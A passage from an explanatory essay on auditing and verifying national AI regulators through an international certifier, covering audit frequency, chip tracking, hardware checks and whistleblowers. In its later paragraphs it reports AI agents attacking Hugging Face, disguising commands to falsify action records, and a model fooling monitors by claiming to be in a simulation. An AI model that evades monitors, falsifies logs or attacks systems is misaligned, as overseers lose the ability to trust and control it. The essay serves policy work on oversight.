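Models can also become safer. When Anthropic re-created features of its incidents in a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. An auditor who had judged Arden's agency by how it handled the older model would have learned little about the newer ones.

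Trager and colleagues reply that the system can respond quickly even if audits are slow. The IAIO would revise its standards regularly, and national regulators would apply the changes and could act against companies at any time. Foreign governments wouldn't have to wait for an audit either. In 2015, Britain decided on its own to stop flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

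This is a good answer for a country with a strong regulator, but it only partly addresses the worry about a weak one. A new rule takes effect when a national agency applies it, and other countries learn whether the agency did so at the next audit. If the IAIO revised its standard every year and audited every six years, Arden could fall five versions behind before anyone checked.

More frequent audits would close much of this gap, and the IAIO could do a full audit every year in the few countries that need one. But even a yearly audit would have missed what happened at OpenAI, where agents went from their first improvised message on 12 May to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months. Only the company or a regulator with continuous access could have caught that in time.

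### What a certifier could check for itself

Everything so far assumes that a country's agency tells the auditors what it knows. A government protecting a secret project would not, so the IAIO would need its own evidence. Computing hardware is the most promising source. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that frontier AI needs a lot of it, that large clusters are hard to hide, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. If TSMC or its customers cooperated, the IAIO could compare chip sales with the chip register.

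It could then check where the chips are. A trusted computer sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is in Arden rather than on another continent, but not which building it is in.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The board describes several methods:

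- **Power and network meters.** Inspectors could attach tamper-detecting meters to existing hardware. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so the readings might reveal a big training run. They can't reveal what the model is learning, or whether the customer is a hospital or an army.
- **Confidential computing.** Some recent chips can run a program without revealing its inputs. Arden's developer could supply a model and the IAIO a secret test, and both would learn only the score. The board doubts that this is secure against every state.
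- **Neutral data centres.** Rival states could build and guard a facility together and run their most sensitive tests there.
- **New chips.** Manufacturers could build the checks into the hardware, so that a chip could prove facts about a training run without exposing secrets.

Trager and colleagues rely on a related idea from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking that a developer trained a model on the hardware it declared. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of that training and see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. An undeclared run would leave snapshots that matched no record.

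Little of this is ready for use between rivals. Experts disagree on whether hardware checks that two hostile states would both trust can be built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which consulted Trager and Harack among other experts, reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A certifier that opened soon would therefore have to start with simpler evidence, such as chip counts, reports from cloud providers and cryptographic records that are hard to fake.

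The ability to rent chips abroad is a serious weakness in any system that tracks hardware. A developer in Arden could avoid its own regulator by training in a country outside the scheme, and the register of Arden's chips would still be accurate. A standard could require Arden's companies to declare foreign training too, but the IAIO could not independently check those declarations unless the other country let it in.

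Chip counts would not have revealed the July attack either, because OpenAI's agents ran on equipment that OpenAI knew about. An auditor would have had to rely on records of the agents' actions, which the agents had been working on ways to falsify. METR found that the agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

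AI monitors can also be fooled. When Anthropic tested new monitoring tools on the transcript of its worst incident, the tools that read the model's reasoning missed it because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A stricter standard could require logs that a model cannot alter and monitors that don't assume its reasoning is true.

People inside the companies may be the best source on a hidden project, since some of them would be building it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as a method of verification. The IAIO could make this protection a condition of certification and give employees a confidential way to reach its auditors, so that a warning about an agency wouldn't have to pass through that agency.
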